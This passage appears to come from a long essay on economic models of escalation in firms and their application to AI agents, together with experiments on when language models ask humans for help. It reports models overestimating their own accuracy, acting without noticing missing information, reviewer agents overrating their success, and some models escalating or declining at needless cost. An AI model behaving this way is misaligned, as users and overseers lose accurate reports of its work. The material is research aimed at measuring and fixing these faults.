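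The assistant also depended on experts, because its maker had trained it on their chats. Over time, the best staff followed its suggestions more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the assistant during their study, but they warn that if the best staff contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions may be worse at solving new problems.

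## AI as the worker or as the expert

The American company used AI as an expert that support staff could consult, while Alibaba used it as a worker that passes hard cases to someone else. Economists have extended Garicano's model to work out how people's roles and pay change when firms can use AI either way and have far more computing than human time. Their papers contain theory and simulations but no data on deployed agents.

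### When people differ in ability

Garicano's 2000 model can't explain who becomes the machinist and who becomes the engineer, because everyone in it is equally able. In *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (2005, journal version 2006), Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg suppose instead that some people learn more easily than others. Knowledge is cumulative in this version, so a supervisor knows everything her machinists know and more. The least able people become workers, more able people answer their questions, and the most able answer whatever is left.

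The best problem solvers also work with the best workers. Better workers ask fewer questions, so a supervisor can serve more of them, and her extra knowledge is worth more on a larger team. Suppose one supervisor can solve 95% of all problems and another 85%, and that h, the time each question takes, is 0.5. A machinist who solves 80% alone takes up a tenth of a supervisor's time, so a supervisor can serve ten such machinists, but only five who solve 60%. If the better supervisor takes the ten better machinists and the other takes the five weaker ones, the two teams together solve 13.75 problems in each unit of time. If the supervisors swap teams, the total falls to 13.25.

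For the same reason, knowledge is most valuable at the top of the hierarchy. Someone who learns to solve another 1% of problems produces 0.01 more if she works alone, but 0.1 more if ten people rely on her. If h halves, 20 people can rely on her and the return doubles. According to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, easier communication therefore widens pay gaps among top managers and between them and workers. The gaps among workers narrow because their jobs require less knowledge. Making knowledge easier to acquire instead increases inequality both within each level and across the whole economy.

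These results hold even if people don't all have the same employer. Workers could pay experts a fee for each answer, or sell their unsolved problems to the experts, and the same people would answer the same questions for the same income. The reasoning can therefore also apply to a firm that rents its AI from a vendor.

### One engineer and her AI agents

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, let firms rent AI agents as well as hire people. Each person has a fixed amount of knowledge, z, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. All AI agents share the same knowledge, z_AI, because every firm can run copies of the same model. An agent can work alone, work under a person, or answer people's questions. It never answers another agent's questions, since both know the same things. (A weaker model survives beside a stronger one only if it needs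 much less computing.)

A worker with knowledge z passes up a share 1 − z of problems, so one problem solver can serve

n = 1/[h(1 − z)]

workers. If she can solve a share s of all problems, the team produces ns.

Suppose h is 0.5 and an engineer who can solve 90% of problems supervises AI agents that can each solve 42.5%. She has time for two questions, so she can serve about 3.5 agents. The agents solve 1.48 problems alone and pass her two. On average she solves 1.65 of those, so the team solves 3.13 in total.

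How much of this the engineer keeps depends on what is scarce. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more agents than people can work with, so some agents have to work alone, earning 0.425 each. Competition then sets the same rent for agents on a team. The engineer's 3.5 agents cost 1.48, which equals what they solve without her help, and she keeps the other 1.65. She would have produced 0.9 working alone.

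More generally, she earns

(1/h) × (s − z_AI)/(1 − z_AI)

Here 1/h is the number of questions she has time for, and the fraction is the chance that she can answer a question the AI couldn't. An engineer who could solve everything would earn 1/h, or 2 in this example, however good the AI was. If h halved, her pay would double. But an engineer who can't solve everything would get harder questions as the AI improved. If the agents could solve 85% of problems, the engineer who solves 90% could answer only a third of their questions. She would earn 0.67, less than she could earn on her own or helping people.

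### Who moves and who gains

The table shows the effect on everybody else's income when people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h is still 0.5. Ide and Talamàs plot this case for an AI that solves 42.5% of problems and for one that solves 85%. The incomes follow from their model and are in units of output. "Any role" means that the AI can produce as well as advise.

| AI | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person | Average person |
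|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Any role, solves 42.5% | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Any role, solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Advice only, solves 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| Advice only, solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |

Without AI, people who can solve more than about 76% of problems answer questions, and everyone else is a worker. An AI that solves 42.5% therefore has a worker's knowledge, and firms use it for routine work. People who can solve more than 70% now supervise AI agents instead of people. Those who can solve between 53% and 70%, all of whom would have been workers before, now answer the human workers' questions. This promotion doesn't always raise their pay. Someone who can solve 60% of problems earns 0.68 as a problem solver, down from 0.69 as a worker.

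People who remain workers have to compete with AI and also get worse help. The least knowledgeable person now consults someone who can solve 53% of problems, down from 76%. Everyone who can solve less than about 61% loses income. An expert who can solve everything now supervises 3.5 agents instead of 8.5 people. She supervises fewer because the agents ask for help more often than her old team did, but she earns more because they cost so much less.

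An AI that solves 85% of problems moves people in the other direction. It answers the questions of roughly the least knowledgeable third, who all earn more than before. Those who can solve less than about 19% of problems also get better help. The rest of that third used to consult people who knew slightly more than the AI, but the AI costs less. People who can solve 76% to 85% of problems used to be experts and now do routine work. The top 5% each supervise about 13 AI agents. People in the middle, who can solve about 63% to 95% of problems, earn less than before.

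Ide and Talamàs prove that AI with a worker's knowledge moves people towards solving problems, while AI with an expert's knowledge moves them towards routine work. The most knowledgeable people always gain, but the least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough. These results hold for any distribution of knowledge, provided h is low enough that nobody works alone before AI arrives. The proof excludes an AI that can solve everything, which would make the most knowledgeable people worse off. It also assumes there is always more work to do. If there were more computing power than work to use it on, everyone who knew less than the AI would be unemployed.

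An AI agent's knowledge is fixed in this model, so it escalates the same number of problems even when asking for help takes less time. But whose job it takes can change. In an economy without AI, people must be able to solve 76% of problems to be experts when h is 0.5. When h is 0.2, that threshold rises to 90%, because each expert can serve more workers and fewer people become experts. An AI that solves 85% of problems would thus push people out of expert jobs in the first economy and out of routine jobs in the second. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the same AI could therefore have opposite effects in rich and poor countries.

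The evidence Ide and Talamàs give for these moves is thin, and they call it anecdotal themselves. They cite a survey in which lawyers working on mergers reported that AI had taken over document review and left junior lawyers more time for complex work. They also cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts had less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that once involved the juniors. Both findings fit the case of AI with a worker's knowledge.

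### AI that can only advise

Some AI systems can't act alone because they aren't capable enough or because regulations don't allow it. Ide and Talamàs therefore also consider AI that can answer questions but can't produce anything. Spare computing has no other use in this case, so its rent falls to zero. A worker who relies on the AI solves a share z_AI of her problems and keeps everything she produces.

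The least knowledgeable person does much better this way, earning 0.85 in the last row of the table instead of 0.43, because AI no longer competes with her for routine work and its advice is free. The most knowledgeable person does worse than when AI can take any role, because she has no cheap agents to supervise and competes with the AI to give advice.

In that last example, everyone who can solve less than about 73% of problems asks the AI and earns the same 0.85. Learning a little more would not raise their earnings, which adds to the worry about skill loss, though the model holds knowledge fixed. People who can solve between 73% and 85% ask other people for help, even though the AI knows more than they do. For example, the AI could answer only a quarter of the questions that someone who solves 80% of problems can't answer alone, and the model allows her to ask only once. If she could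 try the AI and then a person without losing anything, she would always start with the AI.

Total output is higher when AI can take any role, since unsupervised agents can still produce something. But the owners of the computers collect what those agents earn. With an AI that solves 85% of problems, the average person's income is 0.71 if the AI can take any role and 0.87 if it can only advise. With the weaker AI, people earn more if it can take any role. A rule against AI acting alone would therefore reduce output and inequality, and could raise or lower people's total income depending on how good the AI is.

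The customer support study, in which the least skilled staff gained the most, fits the advice-only case. Ide and Talamàs warn against expecting the same result from AI agents that do the work themselves. They cite a study of American job advertisements by Berger and colleagues, in which postings for low-knowledge office jobs fell after the release of ChatGPT while postings for executives rose. This pattern would fit AI in the worker's role, but many other things affected hiring in those years.

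### Strong in one kind of knowledge, weak in another

In these models, an expert knows everything the AI agent knows and more. Real language models, however, are far better than people at some things and worse at others. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) therefore gives knowledge two dimensions. For example, fixing a fault in a company's billing software may require knowledge of code, where the AI is stronger, and of the company's customers, where an employee is stronger. Whoever fixes the fault must know enough about both.

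In the latest version of the paper, from July 2026, AI agents try every problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to a person. Each problem they pass on takes her as long as a new one would, so h is 1. With only one dimension of knowledge, a hierarchy would then be pointless, because the agents would solve the easy problems and leave her with the hard ones. With two dimensions, the agents can also spare her problems that she couldn't have solved.

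Take 100 faults, in proportions that Ide and Talamàs use in a proof:

| Who could fix the fault alone | Faults |
|---|---|
| Both the AI and the person | 10 |
| Only the AI | 30 |
| Only the person | 20 |
| Neither | 40 |

Of 100 faults, a person working alone would fix 30. If the AI tries them first, it passes 60 up to her, and she can fix 20 of those, or 33%. She does slightly better handling the AI's failures because it has removed 30 faults that would have wasted her time and only 10 that she could have fixed. Since computing is plentiful, her pay equals the share of the AI's failures that she can fix.

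If the AI gets better at code, where it is already strong, her pay always rises, because the AI stops asking her about faults she couldn't fix. But it could instead learn more about customers, its weak point, and become able to fix 8 of the 20 faults that used to need her and 24 of the 40 that nobody could fix. It then passes only 28 faults to her, of which she can fix 12, or 43%. Fewer faults need her, but her time is worth more because she can fix a larger share of those she is asked about.

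This doesn't always happen. If the AI had learned to fix 12 of the 20 faults she can fix and 16 of the other 40, she could have fixed only 8 of the 32 it passed up to her, or 25%. She would then do better to ignore its questions and work on new faults. An improvement in the AI's weak dimension raises her pay only if it removes a larger share of the questions she can't answer than of those she can.

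The example also shows a problem with a common measure of what people contribute, which is the gap between an AI's success rate alone and its success rate with human help. When the AI learned more about customers and her pay rose, its own success rate went from 40% to 72%, and the team's from 60% to 84%. The gap fell from 20 points to 12, which makes her look less useful. Ide and Talamàs divide the gap by the AI's failure rate, and the result rises from 33% to 43%. Their measure is right if the person works only on problems the AI couldn't solve, while the plain gap is right if both work on every problem from the start.

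### What an agent should refer

In the example so far, the person has to solve each fault from beginning to end, with no help from the AI's knowledge of code or its failed attempt. Suppose now that they can combine what they know. Of the 40 faults that neither could fix alone, suppose 30 require more knowledge of code than she has and more knowledge of customers than the AI has, but no more than they have between them. If the AI passes on its part of the solution, she can fix 50 of the 60 faults it refers to her, or 83%.

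The same improvement in the AI's knowledge of customers now lowers her pay. The 24 faults that nobody could fix before are all among the 30 they can now fix together, since the AI lacked only knowledge of customers. So every fault it stops referring is one where she was useful. It refers 28 faults, and she can fix 18 of them, or 64%.

Real teams are probably somewhere in between. If they can combine their knowledge on only some of the 30 faults, her pay is a weighted average of the two cases. With these numbers, the improvement raises her pay if they can do so on less than a third of these faults and lowers it if they can do so on more.

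Whether an agent can pass on partial solutions also affects which faults it should refer to a person. If it can't, it should refer those that are simple in code but depend on knowing the customers. A fault that also involves hard code will probably waste her time, even if she knows what the agent is missing. But if the agent can give her a working code change and one precise question about customers, that fault is well worth referring.

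The agent in the model can't choose between these faults, because it detects only that it failed. A real agent that could tell which kind of knowledge it lacked could refer more selectively. But Ide and Talamàs doubt that current systems are good at partial solutions, and quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that AI tools tended either to succeed or to fail without leaving useful intermediate steps. Their model also assumes that a referral takes the same time whether or not the person uses the agent's work. In practice, she would have to read that work and decide whether to trust it, so h could rise.

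In the January 2026 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs called communication "additive" when it passes on only complete solutions and "superadditive" when it combines partial ones. They also let each question take less time than a new problem. When questions take less time, a person answering them can answer more, which multiplies her pay but doesn't change the share of questions she can answer. They also found that if teams can combine partial solutions and people are strong enough in one dimension, the best AI for people's income is as weak as possible in that dimension and as strong as possible in the other. If teams can't combine partial solutions and people are weak enough in one dimension, the best AI is excellent in both.

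What people should learn also depends on communication. An employee who can use the AI's code gains nothing by learning code the AI can already write. If she has to fix each fault by herself, learning some of that code could let her fix more of the faults the AI refers to her.

### Lowering the coordination cost itself

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, assumes that AI leaves everyone's knowledge unchanged but reduces the time a manager spends on each worker. That time covers all of a worker's demands on the manager, so in Garicano's terms it is closest to h multiplied by the share of problems the worker passes up. AI can take over the routine part of these demands, but some decisions still need a person. At a newspaper, for example, AI can draft short news items, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story.

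Let c₀ be the manager's time per worker without AI, f the part that AI can't remove, K the amount of AI, and γ its effectiveness. The time per worker is then

f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

The span of control is 1 divided by this time, so it rises with K but cannot exceed 1/f. If f were zero, the span would grow without limit. Farach uses 0.3 for c₀ and, in one case, 0.06 for f. With these values, a manager can serve 3.3 workers without AI and at most 16.7 with it. By his formula for the number of levels, a firm with 400 workers could go from five levels to three but not to two.

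It matters that f applies to each worker. If a manager instead spent half of each day on reports for the whole project, she could serve only half as many workers, but AI could still widen her span indefinitely by reducing the time each worker needed.

In Farach's calculation, the spans grow so much partly because the workers' knowledge stays the same. In Garicano's model, by contrast, firms teach their workers less when asking for help becomes easier. Farach's calculation therefore fits a firm that has adopted AI but hasn't yet redesigned its jobs.

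He also derives results about managers' pay, under much stricter assumptions. He assumes that the firm has a fixed group of managers, team sizes are proportional to the number of workers each manager can handle, every team has the same average skill, and managers get a fixed share of their team's output. In the long run, pay differences depend on f and on how output rises with team size, not on who benefited from AI first. If AI can reduce one manager's time per worker to 0.03 and another's only to 0.06, the first can eventually handle twice as many workers and, at the values in Farach's simulations, earns about 1.6 times as much. If f is the same for everyone, the pay differences eventually disappear.

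Farach proves that inequality among managers can rise above its long-run level before it falls back. This happens if managers with a lower f also approach their maximum span faster. The size of the rise comes only from a simulation with 20 managers. Their Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone earns the same, rose from 0 to 0.28 and later approached 0.23. The results about pay don't apply to another set of simulations, which matches the best workers with the best managers. The September 2026 version of the paper withdraws an earlier version's claim that managers' pay becomes unequal faster when AI favours skilled managers more strongly.

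Nobody has measured f, and Farach chose its values for illustration. He was partly motivated by a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, which tests whether language models can choose the better of two directions in software and research projects. On average, models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21% when it would emerge only after much more work. The benchmark measures the models' judgment, not the time managers spend, and training improved the results. Some of these decisions may not need a person, because agents can try both directions if doing so takes few resources and can be undone.

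Supervising AI agents may also take a person some time for each agent, but Farach cautions that this needs its own test. Researchers would have to record how long supervisors spend on each agent's decisions before and after AI takes over the routine work.

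## Language models told what a question costs

An AI agent that can guess has to compare the price of a question with the price of a mistake. Suppose a wrong action costs E, asking costs A in the same units, and the person who answers is always right. If the agent's chance of being right is b, acting alone costs (1 − b)E on average and asking costs A. It should therefore ask when

b < 1 − A/E

This is the handover rule from *Knowing When to Ask for Help* for the case where the helper never errs and handing over saves no further computing. The table shows the results when a mistake costs 10. The last column's figures hold if the agent's chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100% across its tasks.

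| Cost of asking | Ask if the chance of being right is below | Share of tasks escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 20% |

If accuracy varied differently across kinds of task, the same prices could have a much larger or smaller effect. For example, an agent that was right 95% of the time on every kind of task would ask about every task at the lowest price and about none at the other two.

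In Garicano's model, a worker always knows whether he has the solution, so his b is either 1 or 0 and every threshold in between leads to the same decisions. An agent's b is usually between 0 and 1, and the agent has to estimate it. If it has a wrong answer but puts its chance of being right at 100%, it won't ask at any price above zero.

### Eight models without a stated price

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured how readily language models escalate when nobody has told them what a question or a mistake costs. In four tasks drawn from large sets of records, the models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. In a fifth task, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, the models tested escalated at least 68%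 of cases. The eight models came from four families, with two sizes from each.

In each test, the model first made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. To separate a model's willingness to act from its opinion of its own accuracy, the researchers added a sentence about how reliable a simple pattern was. For example, they told it that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They then fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses a 50% escalation rate.

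The last column of the next table applies the rule above in reverse. It shows how many times worse a mistake would have to be than a question for that threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
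| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even when a prediction is certain. The line is only a rough summary, since several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose.

None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had no costs to base them on. But a firm that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could see far more escalations, even if its people took just as long to answer and the new model could answer just as many questions correctly. Size doesn't predict how cautious a model is, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

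DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the sentence about accuracy and measured how often each model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of cases without that sentence, and also 30% when told that the pattern was 90% accurate, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 to 97% for Mixtral, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

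GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. The method also assumes that a model uses its own unstated confidence the same way it uses a figure in the prompt. A model might escalate less without the sentence only because the prompt no longer mentions that predictions can be wrong.

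### A wrong estimate or a wrong threshold

Mixtral overestimated its accuracy more than any other model did and still escalated readily, so overconfidence is different from reluctance to ask. The agent with the sales report shows how easily one can be mistaken for the other. Suppose the head office's time zone is the right guess for 70% of such reports, redoing a report costs 10, and a question costs 1. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 90%, so it should ask here.

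One agent wrongly puts its chance of being right at 95%, applies the correct threshold of 90%, and goes ahead without asking. Another correctly puts its chance at 70% but goes ahead whenever its chance is above 50%. Each loses an average of 3 per report, when asking would have cost 1. Someone who sees only the finished reports can't tell which agent has which fault.

If both agents are told that the guess is right 70% of the time, the first will now ask, which shows that it needed better information about its own accuracy. The second will carry on as before because it needs a different threshold. The two errors can also cancel out. An agent that adds 5 points to every estimate and asks below 95% makes the right decisions, but correcting only one of the errors would make some of its decisions wrong.

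### Stating the price

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. They counted a decision as right if the model escalated when the stated accuracy was below 75% or acted when it was above.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy and cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
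| Accuracy and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy, cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The price of a question barely changed the Qwen model's decisions unless the model could reason at length first. The price affected GPT-5-mini's decisions even at its lowest reasoning setting, perhaps because that setting still allows some reasoning. The figures for more reasoning are less precise because they come from 50 cases per condition instead of 250.

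Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations in which it read the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalated if the result was above 1. The cost ratios ranged from 2 to 50. Afterwards, the model made the right decision in 98% to 100% of cases in every test, including those on film ratings, which it hadn't trained on.

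Without the sentence stating its accuracy, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. It still got about 84% of decisions right on hotel bookings and loans, because at extreme cost ratios almost any figure leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, where the figure matters, it got only 48% to 68% right. The training had corrected the model's threshold but hadn't taught it how accurate it was, and in most real tasks nobody tells the model its accuracy.

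### Paying for help at a certain loss

A larger experiment also varied the points deducted for getting help and how good the help was. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model could answer alone or, for a deduction stated in the prompt, consult an expert who was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. It should have consulted the expert when its own chance of being right was below the expert's accuracy minus the deduction.

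At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert left the model with at most −0.5. A wrong answer of its own would have scored 0, so asking was a mistake whatever the model's chance of being right. All seven models still asked, in 21% to 94% of cases. When the penalty rose from 0 to 0.1, asking should have fallen by 10 to 16 percentage points under the rule, but four of the models asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% with no penalty should have increased asking by at least 42 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 to a rise of 6.

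The models asked more often when they were less confident, so they weren't choosing at random. They could also pick the larger of two numbers almost without error. But in a bare arithmetic problem that gave the accuracies and the cost, they chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the same action. When the prompt also gave both expected scores, they chose correctly in 83% to almost 100% of cases. The models therefore seem to struggle mainly with turning a cost into an expected score. These models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the result fits the finding that Qwen3.5-9B used the cost only when it could reason at length.

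The reason a small price made models ask more often is less clear. Adding that the expert replied after 0 seconds also increased asking in five of the seven models, by up to 23 points. Perhaps any further mention of the expert makes models more likely to ask, but the study doesn't establish this. Not every model pays for help at a loss. In a broader test of 46 models, 28 clearly did so in more than 5% of cases.

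Fine-tuning three of the models removed 59% to 87% of their avoidable losses on new questions at prices similar to those in training. However, their choices became less consistent across offers that differed in price and accuracy but had the same expected score. You et al. also left the models unchanged and let a simple external rule choose between the model's answer and the expert's. In a test with eight models, this gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. A rule that used only each model's average accuracy did as well as one that used its confidence in each answer, so in this test the firm would have needed only that average for each model.

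In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead varied the penalty for a mistake, from 0.1 to 100 points. Their models had nobody to ask and could only answer or decline. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. The researchers then applied the correct threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence.

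On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, the outside rule raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale where declining every question scores 0. If the model's stated confidence had been accurate, the rule couldn't have averaged less than 0. So about two thirds of the loss came from using the wrong threshold and the rest from overconfidence. For GPT-5-nano, the rule raised the score from −0.69 to almost exactly 0, so nearly all its loss came from the threshold.

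*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how strongly the wording of the choice can affect whether models answer. In 12 versions of small open models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed that share by less than one percentage point. The models still barely reacted to the threshold when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct, which rules out a misjudged chance of success as the explanation.

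Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in a study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose, though at the higher thresholds they would have scored higher by declining every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in all four models tested, confidence predicted when the model would decline to answer.

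In these experiments, a stated price usually changes a model's decisions much less than it should, unless the model reasons about the price or has trained on such decisions. Some models ask for help at a loss, while others answer when they should decline. The form of the choice probably explains part of this difference, since one line changed the results so much in Moon's test. The purchasing experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which the manager was sometimes unavailable, doesn't show whether the agents would have taken his availability into account themselves, because a policy outside the agents decided when to ask.

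A firm that only writes a lower price per question into its agents' instructions may therefore see no change in escalation, or a fall, instead of the immediate rise the rule predicts.

### Exceptions that go unnoticed

All these tests gave the model the choice directly, but in a long task, an agent first has to notice that there is something to ask about. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 database and software tasks and built three to five gaps into each, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated human, who supplied the missing fact if the question was about one of the gaps. There was no stated penalty for asking.

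With full information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39%. On the software tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The share of gaps they asked about was 14% to 61% in the database tasks and 24% to 36% in the software tasks.

Success falls so steeply partly because an agent has to close every gap to pass. If it had an independent 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would close all four only 13% of the time. But the models also missed most of the gaps in the software tasks even though they had a free source of answers, and lowering the cost of a question can't help with a gap that the agent hasn't noticed.

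Models also fail to notice when their finished work is wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 hard software tasks and then had agents built on the same models review the results. On average, the reviewers put GPT-5.2-Codex's chance of success at 73%, but it had succeeded on 35% of tasks. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

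Scaling every estimate down would correct these averages but wouldn't help much, because the reviewers gave successes and failures nearly the same estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the estimates didn't distinguish successes from failures at all, the best correction would be to give every task an estimate of 35%. The agent would then escalate every task at a threshold of 90% and none at a threshold of 30%.

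Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For Claude, it also raised the share of such pairs that the reviewer ranked correctly from 55% to 64%, but with only 100 tasks the increase could be due to chance.

Small models may be worse still, which matters because they are the natural choice for the worker's role. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks in a computer terminal. All of them were too optimistic, by 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 to 41 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B. Training can help here too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent rewarded for stating a confidence that matched the outcome learned to recognise early which tasks it was likely to fail. It didn't learn to predict which of several attempts at the same task would fail, but it can hand over a hard task at the start without that ability.

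*Knowing When to Ask for Help* argues that better estimates of success help more than a better rule for using them. This is reasonable for its system, where a program applies the threshold. When the model itself decides, the experiments that told models what a question costs suggest that it could fail to make good use of an accurate estimate.

### When it pays to keep a problem

People also keep problems that they should pass on, even when they understand them perfectly well. The injury lawyer in the model by Garicano and Santos does so because only he knows what a claim is worth. The table gives illustrative figures for what he and a more skilled specialist could each make from a claim after the cost of their effort:

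| | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | $700 | $4,500 |
| The specialist | $2,000 | $12,500 |

Suppose the specialist could earn $2,000 on other work in the same time. The lawyer should then refer the strong claims and keep the weak ones, because the specialist would gain nothing by taking them. If she pays him a fixed fee of $3,000 per claim, he refers the weak claims and keeps the strong ones. She would have to pay more than $4,500 to get his strong claims, and at that price he would send her the weak ones as well.

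The problem disappears if the specialist sees the claims first. She wants to keep the strong ones anyway, and she can sell the weak ones to the lawyer for a fixed price of up to $700. Fixed prices therefore work when problems move down to someone less skilled but fail when problems move up, as they do in escalation.

Sharing the specialist's income also encourages the lawyer to refer strong claims, but it can weaken her incentive to work on them. If the cost of her effort rises with its square, as in an example from Garicano and Santos, an even split halves her effort and reduces the value of the strong claim from $12,500 to about $9,400. The more a strong claim is worth, the more tempted the lawyer is to pass off a weak one as strong. In their model, the open market therefore can't handle the most valuable claims, but a partnership can. If the lawyer instead pays a retainer in advance for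 the right to hand over any claim at a set price, he hands over everything.

The part that carries over to trained agents is how rewards affect a decision that depends on information only the agent has. Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, and deducts a for each question. If the human's answer is always right, asking earns 1 − a and guessing earns b on average, where b is the chance that the guess is right. Training therefore favours asking only when b is below 1 − a. This matches the user's interests only if a equals A/E, the cost of a question to the user divided by the cost of a mistake. When a mistake costs the user 10 and a question costs 1, the deduction should be 0.1. A deduction of 0.4 would teach the agent to guess even when its chance of being right was between 60% and 90%, a range in which the user would rather it asked.

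Many tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such tests, according to Moon's summary of Kalai and colleagues, a guess never scores worse than declining to answer. Trinh and colleagues similarly criticize coding benchmarks for giving a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent got by asking. Rewards like these could produce the wrong thresholds in the experiments above, although none of those experiments traced a threshold to its cause in training.

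The lawyer keeps a claim because he knows what it is worth, whereas an agent may keep a problem because training has made it unlikely to ask, or because it hasn't noticed anything wrong. The conflict over effort also mostly doesn't apply to agents, because an agent has no income to share with whoever answers and its developer can change its reward directly.

Agreeing in advance on who handles what, as a law partnership does, resembles applying the threshold outside the model. But the partners can see what each claim brought in, because they bill their clients together. A developer has to find out which problems the agent should have passed on. Trinh and colleagues could do this because they had created the gaps themselves, but in ordinary work nobody has a list of the gaps. The team rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about real gaps and gave it less reward for irrelevant questions.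 The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software work.

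## Coding agents, approval prompts and clarifying questions

The company that runs a coding agent can record when the agent stops and when its user stops it, as Anthropic did for Claude Code in its February 2026 report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Experienced users let more actions through unchecked and also interrupted the agent more often. Garicano's model helps explain the agent's questions, but it explains little about most of what users approved.

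### What the records show

Anthropic used two sets of records. Those from Claude Code cover whole sessions, but only for one product, which people use mostly for programming. The records of requests from other companies' software cover thousands of customers but show only one action at a time. Claude classified the records, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking most of its labels by hand.

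Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them had Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and its next stop.)

These figures don't show how any one person changed. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the report came out had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that much may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Manual approval was also the default, so automatic approval could spread only as users found and changed the setting.

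According to the report summary that Kostov reproduces in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found much less asking in nearly 18,000 coding-agent sessions shared voluntarily by open-source developers. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Anthropic reports that Claude Code generally asks questions more often than users interrupt it, but in *SWE-chat* interruptions were more frequent. The two studies cover different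 users and months, so each could be right about its own sample, but it isn't safe to generalize either result to all users.

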